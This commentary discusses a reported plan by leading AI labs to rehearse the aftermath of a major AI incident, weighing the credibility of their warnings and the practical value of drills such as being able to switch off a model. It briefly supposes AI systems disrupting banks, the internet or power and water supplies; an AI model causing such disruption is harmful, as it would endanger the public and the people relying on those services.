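In October 2026 the news site Axios reported that leading AI companies were privately preparing for the aftermath of a major AI incident. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* names Anthropic and OpenAI among them. Their scenarios involve AI disrupting banks, the internet, or power and water supplies. The companies reportedly expect a major incident within six to twelve months, most likely caused by a cyberattack.

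Tom's Hardware notes that businesses often rehearse emergencies, and finds the date by which the companies expect a major incident, October 2027, more worrying than the rehearsals. Most scenarios have no such deadline. If no major incident has happened by then, either the companies were wrong about the timing or someone prevented it. The prediction would be easier to check if the companies said exactly what counts as a major incident.

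Lawson sees the rehearsals as partly a form of persuasion. Axios reported that the companies were also racing to educate members of Congress, and Lawson argues that Congress is the real audience for these stories, which he thinks encourage policies that benefit the companies telling them.

The companies' worry is better evidence of danger than a television film, because the companies know what their unreleased models can do. But they also have a commercial interest in the rules Congress writes, so outsiders can't accept the worry without checking it. A company could make its warning more credible by showing Congress the test results behind it.

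The rehearsals could be useful even if the companies are exaggerating the danger. A company might discover that nobody has the authority to switch off a model at night, or that it has no way to reach the electricity companies quickly. It could fix the first problem itself and tell the electricity companies about the second. The public has mostly heard about the possible disaster, which frightens people without telling them how to prepare. A hospital that learned how long it might have to manage without the internet could at least print its patient records.
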